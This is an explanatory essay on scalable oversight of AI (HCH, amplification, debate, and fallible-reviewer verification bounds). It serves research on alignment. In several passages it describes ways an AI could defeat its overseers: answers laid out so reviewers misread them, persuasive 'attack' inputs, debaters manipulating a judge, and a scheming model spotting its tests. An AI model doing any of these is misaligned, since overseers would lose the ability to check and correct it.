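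In the basic version, weak HCH, copies exchange ordinary text up and down the tree. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), copies in strong HCH can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu warns that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

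The formal difference in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* is that messages in strong HCH can contain pointers to text of any length. A copy can then pass on a million-page record by sending its address. This lets the copies simulate any computer program that eventually stops. They store the program's memory as a chain of linked pieces, and each copy carries out one step and hands the next copy a pointer to the result.

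Without pointers, a copy can't pass on more text than it can write. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gets around part of this limit by having copies ask about one step and one memory cell at a time. To find the program's state at step 1,000,000, a copy asks for the state at step 999,999 and for the contents of the cells next to the one in use. The step number stays short even when the number of steps is exponential, so every message fits. The tree of copies is astronomically large, and the proof assumes that every copy does its small part correctly.

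### When several answers fit the definition

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that *J* = *R*[*J*] has at least one solution if *J* may answer at random, but there may be many. For example, if Hugh repeats the machine's answers, every possible set of answers satisfies the equation.

Some solutions could be harmful. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it imagines a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy then returns it because every other copy does. *Implementing our considered judgment* had already discussed such a virus and called the extreme case unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and would be very unlikely to answer those with a virus. It takes milder versions more seriously, since a brute-force search through possible answers might find one that is very persuasive but wrong.

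The essay's remedy is for the copies to scrutinise their own reasoning in extreme detail, which it compares to computing with unreliable parts. Checking helps if it removes errors faster than it adds them. (Later proposals for low-bandwidth overseers, who see only very short messages, address the same danger.) If scrutiny isn't enough, the essay falls back on well-founded questions, where every chain of subquestions ends in one that Hugh answers alone. Those answers determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top, so only one solution remains. In his reply to cousin_it, Christiano accepts that without this condition HCH isn't uniquely defined, and says he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good solution by itself.

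Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asks what is gained if Hugh only passes on smaller questions, since the result is just what he would have worked out unaided, but faster. This is a fairly mild objection to a definition, because what Hugh would conclude with far more time is close to what Christiano wanted to define. A unique answer can still be a bad one, though, and the tram example has a unique answer even if Hugh can't add.

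### Harth's two hypotheses

Someone who defines the right answer as whatever HCH returns can't discover that HCH is wrong. Harth makes that discovery possible by assuming that each question already has a correct answer and asking what the ideal overseer would need to reach it.

For amplification the ideal is HCH. For debate, Harth defines a stricter game than the one about Alaska and Bali, called ideal debate:

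1. Alice answers the question and gives an explanation, which is a list of statements. The last one says that the others imply her answer.
2. Bob points to any statement on the list.
3. Alice either explains that statement in the same way or ends the debate.
4. When she ends it, the judge tries to verify the statement Bob last pointed to. Alice wins if the judge succeeds, and Bob wins if the judge remains unsure.

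Both debaters are as strong as possible, the judge is a person, and Alice must stop eventually.

Harth gives each statement a difficulty *d*, which measures how hard it is for this judge to verify. A statement can be easy to understand and still have a high *d*. Harth sets the scale so that the judge can verify any statement with *d* up to 1.

Suppose Alice claims that there are infinitely many primes. She explains that any finite list of primes leaves one out, a statement with *d* = 3 for this judge. She loses if she stops there, but she can go on to explain that multiplying the listed primes and adding 1 gives a number that none of them divides (*d* = 0.8), and that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor (*d* = 0.9). If the steps linking these statements are even easier, the hardest statement Bob can point to has *d* = 0.9, and Alice wins.

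Harth's Factored Cognition Hypothesis for ideal debate says that this is possible for every question in some set *Q*:

min_*T* max_*p* *d*(*p*) ≤ 1,

where *T* is a complete plan by Alice for explaining the correct answer, *p* is a path that Bob can take through the plan, and *d*(*p*) is the difficulty of the statement where the path ends. Harth proves that this holds exactly when every correct answer can be explained, in finitely many stages, by statements the judge can verify. The hypothesis for HCH is simply that HCH, with a given person, time limit and message format, answers every question in *Q* correctly.

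Either hypothesis can be false, depending on the judge. It might hold for a mathematician but fail for a child on the same set of questions. One hypothesis can also hold where the other fails. Alice knows the proof about primes and only has to present it, while Hugh has to think of asking whether a finite list always leaves a prime out, which many people wouldn't. If one explanation in 10,000 is easy and Hugh has time to try 100 at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it.

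The hypothesis for debate is only that an honest Alice can win, which leaves open whether a dishonest one can too. *d* measures whether the judge can verify a true statement and does not account for false statements that the judge accepts. Some questions, such as how much three minutes on a tram are worth, have no independent correct answer. For these, the hypotheses cannot be tested and the definition remains a stipulation.

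### Many brief thinkers

Harth doubts that HCH would be superintelligent, mainly because Hugh runs out of time to improve his questions. People ask better questions as they understand a problem better. Harth models this by assuming that each answer increases understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so *t* questions multiply it by (1 + *c*)^*t*. If perfect answers from his copies add 10% each and Hugh can ask 50 questions in his hour, his understanding grows about 117-fold. A lone thinker who gains a thousandth as much per question overtakes him after about 48,000 questions, and can keep going for decades. Hugh also receives everything as text, which is a poor way to learn a skill that takes practice.

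Zhu's FAQ suggests that a copy can get around the time limit by writing down its partial progress and asking another copy to continue, so a chain of copies can imitate one person thinking for a very long time. This gives HCH as many rounds of asking and answering as it needs, but everything learned still has to fit into the notes. For problems that take a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as building a rocket without knowing calculus, the FAQ relies on strong HCH and its shared memory. Zhu admits some confusion about how this would work in detail.

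The FAQ also argues that time can make up for talent. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic alone in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years, but would still finish the proof. The conclusion depends entirely on this assumed trade-off between time and IQ, for which the FAQ offers no evidence. The trade-off might fail at some level, and *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a case where it does. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgement would still play terrible chess and have silly views on political economy. The essay suggests that adults are past a threshold, because they know to ask how to approach a question and have days to work through the reply. It concedes that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests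 that adults would fail too, though their considered judgement would probably still be much wiser than they are.

Christiano guessed that a limited tree, with ten levels, ten questions per copy and a day for each copy, could roughly go from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work. That leaves room for a great deal of trial and error, which makes up for some badly chosen questions, but one of the copies still has to recognise the good answer.

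### What the 2018 experiments tested

The toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues were an early test of whether a model can learn from a target of this kind. The program that stood in for Hugh split the questions as follows:

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle of 64 items many times | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
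| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition and evaluate its parts | 6,000 |
| Find the label on a connected group of points | Move to a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the next point on the way and ask from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill one blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

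To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, for example, the program queries the item's position after six shuffles, then queries where that position leads after six more, and looks up the last shuffle directly.

This training could have been unstable, because the model learns from answers built out of its own earlier answers, and those answers change as the model improves. Mistakes can also build up, since a hard answer depends on several easier ones being right. Christiano and colleagues made the tasks harder only once the model got 85% of its training questions right. The model learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning. Each question took about twice the computation, but this training needed far fewer calls to the program than ordinary training needed examples.

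The program's decompositions were correct by design, and every question had a known answer. Harth's hypothesis for HCH was therefore true from the start, so the experiments tested only whether training could get close to HCH when that hypothesis holds. They couldn't show whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

Christiano and colleagues expect that people can decompose complex real tasks, largely because the split can be inefficient as long as it helps at all. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. Human organisations also often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies wouldn't have. This is a reasonable case for expecting some improvement, but it doesn't establish how many rounds the improvement would last. Researchers have since used decomposition in other work, including the 2021 recursive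 summarisation listed in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Experiments that divide an argument between people could test whether people can split hard problems well enough.

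## The view that limits and mistakes belong in the model

The theorems about debate limit the judge's time but assume that every small check is correct. HCH counts Hugh's mistakes as part of the right answer. Zhang and colleagues instead count mistakes as errors, assume that a reviewer sometimes makes them, and work out what guarantee remains.

In their set-up, the verifier is a person who questions a single AI about a fixed claim. Unlike the oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this person can be wrong, so the method suits only claims that are true or false regardless of what the person thinks, such as the claim that the conference organiser's schedule has no conflicts.

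The review runs in rounds. In each round, the organiser picks something to check, the AI supplies the relevant details, and the organiser carries out the check. The claim is accepted once a certain number of checks have passed. It is rejected if any check fails or if the rounds run out first, so a rejected claim may well be true. The theorems allow for imperfect execution but still assume perfect obedience.

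### How a false claim gets through

A false claim can pass a check because the check was made in the wrong place or because the person checking made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues quantify each of these causes.

The ideal false-pass bound, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, whatever the AI answers. If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements and the organiser checks one requirement at random, *q* is 0.99.

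The execution bound, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly, regardless of the AI's latest answer or anything that happened earlier. It therefore applies to the hundredth check of the day as well as the first.

A false claim fails whenever the check would expose it and the person also does the check correctly. The chance of this is at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the chance that the claim passes is at most

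1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

For the schedule, an organiser who executes 95% of checks correctly has a combined bound of 1 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.9905. This is the worst case, in which every mistake lets the false claim through. In practice, some mistakes would make the organiser reject a false claim for the wrong reason.

### Betting against a false claim

The organiser keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by the combined bound. The organiser accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20.

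A passed check on the schedule multiplies the value by only about 1.01. If the combined bound were 1/2, each pass would double the value, and five passes would be enough to reach 20. The probability that the schedule is free of conflicts also depends on how often the AI's schedules are right to begin with, so a value of 20 does not mean that this probability is 95%.

By the soundness theorem, the probability that a false claim ever reaches the threshold is at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses. The proof can be understood through gambling. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each check. A pass multiplies the money by 1 over the combined bound, and a failure loses it all. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most the combined bound, so the bets are at best fair and the gambler's average wealth never rises above £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is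 therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would be above £1 (this is Ville's inequality). The AI may adapt its answers to everything that has happened so far, but this doesn't turn any of the bets in the gambler's favour.

The completeness theorem concerns a true claim and an honest AI, which may still sometimes cite the wrong record. Let *a* be the lowest chance that the AI's answer in a given round is adequate. If *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold and the organiser has time for *K* rounds, the claim is accepted with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over those rounds. This holds because, whatever happened before, the answer is adequate and the check correct with probability at least *a* × *c* in each round, and a true claim passes every check if both happen in all *K* rounds. If *a* and *c* are both 1, the product is 1, and the procedure becomes an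 ordinary interactive proof.

Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent. But *c* appears in both, so a careless organiser needs more checks to catch a false claim, and each extra check is another chance to reject a true one.

### A schedule with a hundred requirements

In the schedule that Zhang and colleagues use, ten sessions produce 100 requirements. Ten of these are for individual sessions, each of which must fit the times when its speakers and room are available. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of sessions, because each pair has one requirement not to clash over a room and another not to clash over a speaker. The organiser writes out this list before talking to the AI, so the AI can't influence it.

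Suppose that the only problem is that a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Applying the formulas with a 5% target gives the following numbers, if the AI's answers are always adequate:

| Checks the organiser executes correctly | Random checks needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim survives them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 299 | 74% |
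| 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 95% | 314 | 0.00001% |
| 90% | 332 | practically zero |

Mistakes hardly affect the protection against false claims. An organiser who gets one check in 20 wrong needs only 15 more checks than a perfect one. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 0.95³¹⁴, or about one in ten million. This is a lower bound, and the proof treats any mistake as enough to reject a true claim. An organiser who misreads 10:30 as 10:20 may still correctly see that two sessions don't overlap. The actual chance could therefore be much higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

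The target for false claims sets a minimum number of checks, and the target for true claims sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues use the term "effective region" for the review lengths that meet both targets. If the organiser is right in 95% of checks and wants to guarantee a true claim an 80% chance of surviving, the review can have at most four checks. The target for false claims requires at least 314, so no length works. A suitable length exists only if the organiser makes no more than about one mistake in 1,340 checks.

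The organiser could make every comparison seven times and go with the majority. If the slips are independent, each check is then right 99.98% of the time, and a true claim has at least a 94% chance of surviving. This takes about 2,100 comparisons, and it doesn't help with a mistake the organiser makes every time, such as misunderstanding how the records show time zones.

Checking all 100 requirements once would take about a third as many checks as random sampling, which draws some requirements repeatedly and may leave others out. A perfect organiser would then know the answer for certain. One who is right 95% of the time would miss Lee's clash at most 5% of the time, although a true claim would still be guaranteed only a 0.6% chance of being accepted. Random sampling saves work only if each draw is more likely to expose a problem. For example, if a faulty schedule always broke at least ten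 requirements, a perfect organiser would need 29 random checks.

Real reviewers would probably rather check whatever seems suspicious than draw requirements at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random draw. Checks of suspicious entries then add no guaranteed evidence, because the AI's answers may have steered the organiser towards those entries. With a one-in-five chance of a random draw in each round and 90% accuracy, the organiser needs 1,663 passes. A review limited to 20 rounds would never accept a false schedule, because it could not accept any schedule.

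### Five small checks or one exact one

Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. Zhang and colleagues' other example has this property. An AI claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 grids of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, gives a third matrix, *C*. (All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers stay small.) A reviewer could multiply *A* and *B* in full and compare all 400 entries, or use a shortcut that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977:

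1. Pick a random column *t* of twenty 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply *B* by *t*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *t*, and see whether the two answers agree.

If *C* is right, the two answers always agree. If *C* has a wrong entry in, say, its seventh column, changing the seventh number in *t* from 0 to 1 changes the two answers by different amounts. They can therefore agree for at most one of those values, so the check misses the error at most half the time and *q* is 1/2. For the full multiplication *q* is 0, so a false claim can get through only if the reviewer makes a mistake.

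To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues need a value of *c* for each. They use the formula

*c* = *f* × e^(−ℓ/*r*).

The factor *f* rises with the reviewer's expertise and the effort they put into the check, up to a maximum of 1. The cognitive load ℓ measures how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The scale *r* rises with expertise, so an expert makes fewer mistakes under a given load. Both reviews have the same total effort budget. In the example, *f* is 0.995 for every check and *r* is about 3.4.

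The aim is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time:

| Review | Accepts a false claim at most | Accepts a true claim at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication, load 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks, loads 0.010 to 0.014 | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One full multiplication, load 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Five small checks, load 0.03 each | 3.3% | 88.7% | No |

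In the first two rows, the five small checks meet both targets. The exact check misses one, because a single mistake in it is enough to let a false claim through, whereas a false claim has to pass all five small checks. Four small checks would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones.

Halving the load of the full multiplication, as in the third row, removes the advantage. The full multiplication then meets both targets and is better for true claims. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it meets the target for false claims whenever its load is at most 0.157.

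The last row applies the same formulas to a different assumption about the small checks. Five of them take 11,700 additions and multiplications, a quarter fewer than the 15,600 for the full product. But their assumed loads add up to only 0.06, less than a third of the full product's 0.20. If load were proportional to arithmetic, each small check would have a load of 0.03, and the five together would miss the target for true claims. Load needn't be proportional to arithmetic, particularly when both reviewers have a calculator, as they do here. But the comparison depends almost entirely on load, which nobody has measured.

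Zhang and colleagues say that these values are illustrative and that nobody has tested whether people can do such checks reliably. Their simulations use a second AI in place of the reviewer, so they don't supply a value of *c* either. The mathematics shows that splitting a review into small checks can help a fallible person, but only if each piece becomes much easier. Someone would have to find out whether this holds for a given task.

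Measuring *c* is hard because the bound has to hold against an AI that is trying to cause mistakes. Such an AI could give accurate answers but lay them out so that the reviewer is likely to misread them. Reviewers' average success rate in a study with a cooperative AI would therefore be weak evidence about *c*.

### Showing the overseer less

One response is to restrict what the person sees. Christiano proposes this for amplification in *Universality and security amplification*, where he distinguishes two ways a well-meaning overseer can go wrong. An overseer might behave destructively by chance, on one day in a million. Combining several copies helps, because they are unlikely to fail on the same day. But a clever argument might persuade the overseer to sabotage the work, and ten copies who read the same argument would all be persuaded. Christiano calls an input like this an attack.

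His solution relies on attacks being complicated. If the group can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack that works on one person, no copy ever sees an attack, even if the original question contained one. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it would be to come up if he picked questions at random. "When did this happen?" is simple because it comes up in answering many other questions, such as those about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. A subquestion is simpler than the question it came from as long as nobody could easily guess the original from it. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

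William Saunders named the resulting kinds of overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each input and can read as much of it as time allows, like the copies of Hugh who each spent an hour on the tram question. A low-bandwidth overseer can only process inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to both the question and the answers that come back from other copies. The overseer may forward longer material to another copy, but only without looking at it.

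Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ different inputs contains no attack, and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders equates 10⁸ inputs with about ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a greyscale image, and 10³⁰ with about 38 words or 24 pixels. An overseer limited to 10⁸ inputs would therefore see only about ten words at a time.

People could test the lower figure. Christiano estimates that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million a year. He thinks that if they deliberately looked for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work could then be worth as much as 10⁸ random questions. He would be surprised if it turned up an attack on a careful overseer.

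With so few possible inputs, trainers could record the person's answer to every one and then use the table of answers in the person's place. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ answers would take about 420 working years, which is expensive but possible for a large organisation. Saunders uses this as a practical test of whether low-bandwidth overseers could do a task. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in a fixed table could do it should also doubt that the overseers could.

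Keeping inputs short protects each copy but does not necessarily protect the group. A copy might ask what the user wants, receive a description of the user's values, and then ask which action is best according to that description. Each question looks harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for a description that may be wrong. Christiano accepts that the overseer would need to understand this danger to avoid it.

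Another objection came from Christiano's 2018 competition, *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. The user eric_langlois won $3,000 for pointing out that a system of very simple parts can often run any computer program. An attacker might write an input that makes the whole group carry out a malicious program, even though no single copy sees anything suspicious. Langlois credits Saunders with the point that giving each copy only short inputs could make this worse, because no copy would see enough to recognise the attack.

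### What people know but can't take apart

Low-bandwidth oversight also gives up much of what people are good at. Wei Dai uses the example of translation. People who have learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new sentence when they see all of it. But they can't explain most of what they know, so they can't turn it into instructions for copies of themselves who each see two or three words. Christiano agrees that translation quality will fall. After enough splitting, the system may have no knowledge of French and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the person in such a system an "impoverished overseer".

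Dai thinks the same thing would happen to the skills that make an overseer safe. To help someone, an overseer has to notice when a request is ambiguous, guess what the person would object to, and balance their different wishes. People do most of this without knowing how. Copies who work on fragments would take requests too literally and often miss a second meaning. If Hugh's job is to define a good answer, cutting his inputs to ten words changes the definition, and perhaps removes the common sense that made him a good choice.

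Christiano would keep splitting tasks anyway and accept the loss. The overseers don't need to know French if the system as a whole can learn to use French speakers and books on French. He hopes for a small core of reasoning that understands users poorly at first but improves as more copies work together. Dai had asked about translating a sentence that said some undisciplined children in a class couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano sketched how copies might divide the sentence into two phrases, list the plausible meanings of each, and judge which combinations make sense. This method soon finds the most obvious meaning, but he conceded that finding a subtler one might take a search through a large database of examples.

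Dai replied that learning from outside experts brings back the original problem. An attack can get in if the system takes in what they say in large pieces, but small pieces leave out what the experts can't put into words. The method for translation also requires good explicit linguistics, which may be harder for an AI to learn than translation itself.

*Prize for probable problems* also limits Christiano's goal to finding safe counterparts to particular training methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He isn't trying to compete with every other kind of AI, and he excludes systems that learn by copying human experts, among others. This largely answers the complaint about French, but not the one about safety, because an overseer who never has to translate still has to understand what the user is asking for.

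Christiano made a similar argument about recognising images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested that overseers who see only fragments could classify the picture too. A commenter on Saunders's essay replied that this works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

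Saunders became more nervous about amplification. With a high-bandwidth overseer, the AI learns from people how to reason, so it is fairly natural to expect it to share their common sense. A low-bandwidth overseer requires people to first work out how to reason in explicit steps, which the AI then learns. Saunders warns people who find the high-bandwidth version plausible not to count Christiano's confidence as further evidence, because Christiano was mainly confident in the low-bandwidth version.

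## The view that the ideal judge assumes away the problem

Zhang and colleagues allow for a reviewer's mistakes but still assume that the reviewer follows the procedure. Critics of debate and amplification argue that such assumptions take for granted what the methods were supposed to deliver.

Some of the criticisms are about the model. They imply that even a judge who behaved exactly as the theorem assumes would not give people what they want. Others are about applying the theorem to real judges, who critics say do not resemble the one it assumes. Better judges or easier questions might answer criticisms of the application, but criticisms of the model call for a different protocol.

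### Rewarding the more valuable answer

Joe Collman's argument in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* is about obedience, and it grants almost everything else. The debaters play optimally, and the judge only ever comes to believe true statements. In the example of "What is 2 + 2?", the argument that the judge will choose Bob's plan for a safer world over Alice's "4" has five premises:

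1. A judge who cares about consequences is always implicitly asking which verdict would be best for the world.
2. Once the stakes are high enough, the judge acts on that question and ignores the instruction to pick the best answer.
3. With optimal play the stakes are always high, because debaters this capable have extremely valuable information to offer.
4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question. Nothing about 2 + 2 makes arithmetic the best use of Bob's turn.
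5. The verdict is also a training signal, so a win for Bob makes future answers more like his.

The judge therefore picks Bob, and the debaters learn to ignore questions. Bob could say "4" first and then describe his plan. But if answers have a maximum length, answering the question leaves less room for the plan. This hardly matters when the answer is "4", but it would if the answer took a page.

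One commenter objects that the judge doesn't have to choose between the answers, and can mark "4" as correct while still acting on Bob's plan. Collman agrees, so the argument depends on the fifth premise. Collman compares the situation to a burning building in which somebody has asked when to have lunch. Alice says there is a fire, and Bob says one o'clock would be best. Everyone now knows about the fire, whoever wins, but a judge who also wants to hear about the next danger has a reason to reward Alice.

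Most of the fixes Collman considers also fail because of the training signal. Trainers could throw away every answer that a human judges, and show users only answers judged by an AI that predicts human verdicts, but the human's verdict would still shape future answers. Trainers could look for a judge who follows rules on principle, but a strong debater might talk the judge out of it. They could add a third AI to argue for following the rules, but if a persuasive argument for the rules existed, Alice would already have used it.

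The commenter also points out that if rewarding Bob is bad for training, a sensible judge will see this and refuse, so either there is no problem or Bob has manipulated the judge. Collman answers that both cases can occur and are hard to tell apart. If a well-behaved system sometimes has good reason to ignore a question, a trainer who sees a system ignore one learns little about whether something has gone wrong. This argument is better than the original because it works even if judges are usually right to reward Bob.

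Collman is over 99% confident that the problem exists for optimal play before human judges who care about consequences, but only 70% confident that in practice there is no trivial fix and trainers can't safely ignore the problem. Collman concedes that yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions seem to remove it in practice, though they make the system more limited. For example, it couldn't point out that a question rests on a misunderstanding. Debates in which the judge sees only one small step should also suffer less, because a judge who has to check a step and sees only the conclusion "don't check this step", without the reasoning behind it, will probably check the step.

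These concessions cover most of the formal theory. In the debate about primes, the judge *H* only has to test one number and has no values that could conflict with doing so. Collman's argument therefore challenges the theory's application. But it does show a tension between assuming optimal debaters and assuming a judge who follows the rules, because the closer the debaters come to optimal play, the more they can offer a human judge for breaking the rules.

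### Reporting a belief or enforcing a rule

An obedient judge still needs good instructions, and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that it is hard to say what they should be. He imagines a judge who can add two numbers but no more, and a debate about the sum of a long list. The debaters are supposed to settle it by halving the list, as they did with the primes.

The judge could be told to report honestly which answer seems more likely to be true. Early in training, both debaters make false claims all the time, so if Bob catches Alice giving a wrong sum for one half, this is only weak evidence that his own total is right. The judge hardly changes their mind, and Bob gains little from finding the error.

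Late in training, if Alice answers first, she can take the correct answer and leave Bob with a wrong one, and the honest judge comes to expect this. Alice can then say "92" and refuse to explain. Bob says 91 and gives 50 and 41 as the sums of the two halves, but the judge can't check either figure and sides with Alice because she is usually right. Alice has no reason to break her answer down, since each further claim would give Bob something to attack.

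The other possibility is to enforce rules of debate regardless of what the judge believes. But whoever gets the last word has an advantage if unanswered statements count as true, and debaters have an incentive to say as little as possible if the first one caught in a falsehood loses. There may be better rules, but since the verdict no longer depends on what the judge thinks, somebody has to show that they favour the truth.

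Paul Christiano answered with a recursive rule. When no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. When there is time for more steps and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it in the remaining time. A debater who justifies an answer then beats one who doesn't. Christiano acknowledged that the main open research question is how much the judge can infer from this. He added that if debate works, the two kinds of judging eventually agree, since the rules will favour the better answer and the judge will know that they do, but this argument assumes that debate works and so can't be used to show that it does.

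Demski came to think that the problem with the order of answers can be fixed, for example by not telling the judge who answered first. The general dilemma can also be solved for counting primes, where the judge enforces a rule about the last disputed number and a theorem shows that the rule works. Nobody has a comparable theorem for questions about tram lines. For such questions, Demski's dilemma is an objection to the model, because even a perfectly obedient judge needs a rule to follow.

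### A judge who can be fooled

Demski's later essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* replaces the perfect judge with a fallible one. Demski imagines a person who checks routes for a travelling salesman and approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without looking at the distance.

With a fallible judge, the opening answer is likely to be manipulative. Later statements must then correct the judge's mistakes, whereas Irving and colleagues use each extra statement to reach harder questions. Demski therefore thinks this version of debate more naturally supports a claim about NP than one about PSPACE.

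The correction also assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. In Demski's scoring system, a debater who convincingly defeats the previous argument gains one point, and the opponent loses two. For example, one AI suggests spending a $100 bill on a kitten. The other gains a point by objecting that the owner may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. It then loses two points when the first replies that a friend would take the kitten.

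The heavier penalty is there to make a debater concede when it has no honest reply. But it can also silence an honest one. Suppose Bob can expose a lie of Alice's, and she would then fool the judge with probability *p*. If the exchange ends there, Bob expects to score

1 − 2*p*,

so he should speak up only if *p* is below 1/2.

In the comments, Rohin Shah points out that if every argument, honest or not, has some reply that would convince this judge, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski largely accepts this, and also concedes that the original case for the unequal scores was weak. The remaining hope is that honest replies are easier to find during training. A protocol can make good use of a somewhat reliable judge, but the judge must have that reliability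 to begin with.

Shah also says that the comparison with complexity classes was meant to give a sense of how far a protocol extends its judge's abilities, not to show that people can faithfully carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. Demski replies that we then learn little from it about messier questions or about safety. Shah seems to agree, and wonders whether anybody thinks otherwise. So this criticism is about how the PSPACE theorem is applied, and it only has force against people who cite the theorem as evidence that debate with human judges is safe.

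### Tasks without clear criteria

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define correctness as what the raters say, which avoids the question of whether the raters are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe tasks for which this doesn't work. All four authors are at the UK AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, is an inventor of debate.

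Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about others, on which human judgement is "systematically flawed".

The main example is a plan to have AI agents do most of the research on making their successors safe. The research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Measuring this directly would be reckless, because it would mean giving the AI a real chance to cause serious harm and seeing what it does. Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much these reveal.

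Science has often recovered from bad judgement of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But an overly optimistic safety estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

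A client can perhaps decide what counts as an acceptable contract clause, but whether the next AI is scheming doesn't depend on what the reviewers conclude, so giving them authority doesn't make their answer correct. People may still be tempted to treat the reviewers' judgement as the standard, because they have nothing else to compare the answer with.

Training an AI on reviewers' approval can also make the mistakes harder to find, because it removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

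A debate or an amplification tree would split the estimate into smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next AI is scheming. Experts could easily disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues say that current protocols assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, which is unrealistic for such questions. But they think splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and they leave open how often that is true in alignment research. Their criticism is of the application, since a judge as accurate on the pieces as the protocols assume would not have this trouble.

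### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' argument about combining evidence goes further, because it applies even to a judge who rates every piece correctly. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each paper reports a test that the AI passed. An AI that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming AI passes each test independently with probability 1/2 if the theory is right, and passes them all if the theory is wrong. The theory has an 80% chance of being right, and before the tests there was a 50% chance that the AI was scheming.

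For any single paper, the chance that a scheming AI would pass is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

A judge who treats the papers as independent multiplies ten of these together and gets about 0.006. The judge concludes that the chance of scheming is 0.006/1.006, or about 0.6%.

But the theory is right or wrong for all ten papers at once. The chance that a scheming AI passes every test is really

0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

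so the chance of scheming is 0.201/1.201, or about 17%. This is 28 times the judge's figure, although the judge rated every paper correctly. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would bring the mistaken estimate to practically zero and leave the correct one at about 17%.

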